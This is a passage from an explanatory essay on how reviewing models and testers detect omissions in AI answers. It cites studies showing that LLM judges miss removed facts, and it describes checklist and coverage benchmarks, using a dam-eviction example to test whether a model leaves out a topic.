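These results apply to a corpus only by analogy. In AbsenceBench, the model has the original document, and in the test with rules, it can work out the right answer from the material it is given. An inspector who suspects a slanted corpus usually has neither the unfiltered collection nor a rule for which aspects of a dam deserve a mention. The reviewing model may also have learned from a corpus with the same gap. If it had never read about the evictions, it could not notice that another model's answer omitted them.

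### Turning absence into presence

Reviewers catch omissions better if they start with a list of what should be there and look for each item. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested reviewing models on notes that AI systems might write after a medical consultation. Each pair of notes differed by one error, and the team measured how often a model gave the flawed note the lower score, which guessing would achieve half the time. Across eight designs, the models were right 79% to 94% of the time when the team had added or altered something, but only 50% to 63% when it had removed a fact.

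Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several answers did not solve the problem. It helped to have the reviewer list the facts established in the consultation transcript, then check the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. Human reviewers may be less prone to overlooking omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

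Answers about a contested subject have no transcript, so the list has to come from another source, such as people. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark with 60 questions on which people wrote their opinions. The benchmark groups people with similar views, and a judging model estimates how well an answer represents each person. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes another benchmark, PluralEval, which extracts separate opinions from crowd discussions and checks which of them a model's answers express. Both benchmarks measure coverage, the extent to which answers include the viewpoints people hold.

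For the dam, a tester could collect accounts from former villagers, workers, engineers and court records, and list the effects they mention. The tester would then ask the model an open question, such as what the dam's main effects were, and check each answer for every item on the list. A reviewing model can do this check from the text, for example by judging whether an answer mentions that people lost their homes.

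Suppose none of 100 independent answers mentions the evictions. If the model mentioned them at least 3% of the time, the chance of this result would be at most 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester could conclude that the model rarely brings them up. The tester could then ask directly what happened to the people in the valley. A correct and detailed answer would show that the model can describe the evictions but seldom does so unprompted, which points to thinning or post-training rather than exclusion. If the model could not answer, the cause might be exclusion, or there might never have been enough text about the villages for it to learn from.

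The result depends on who wrote the list. If the tester asked only the power company and people who had read about the dam in the national press, the evictions might not be on the list, and a model that never mentioned them could get full marks. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a list reflects who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. It suggests using separate lists for different groups, and recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly on views that may be unfamiliar to the judge.
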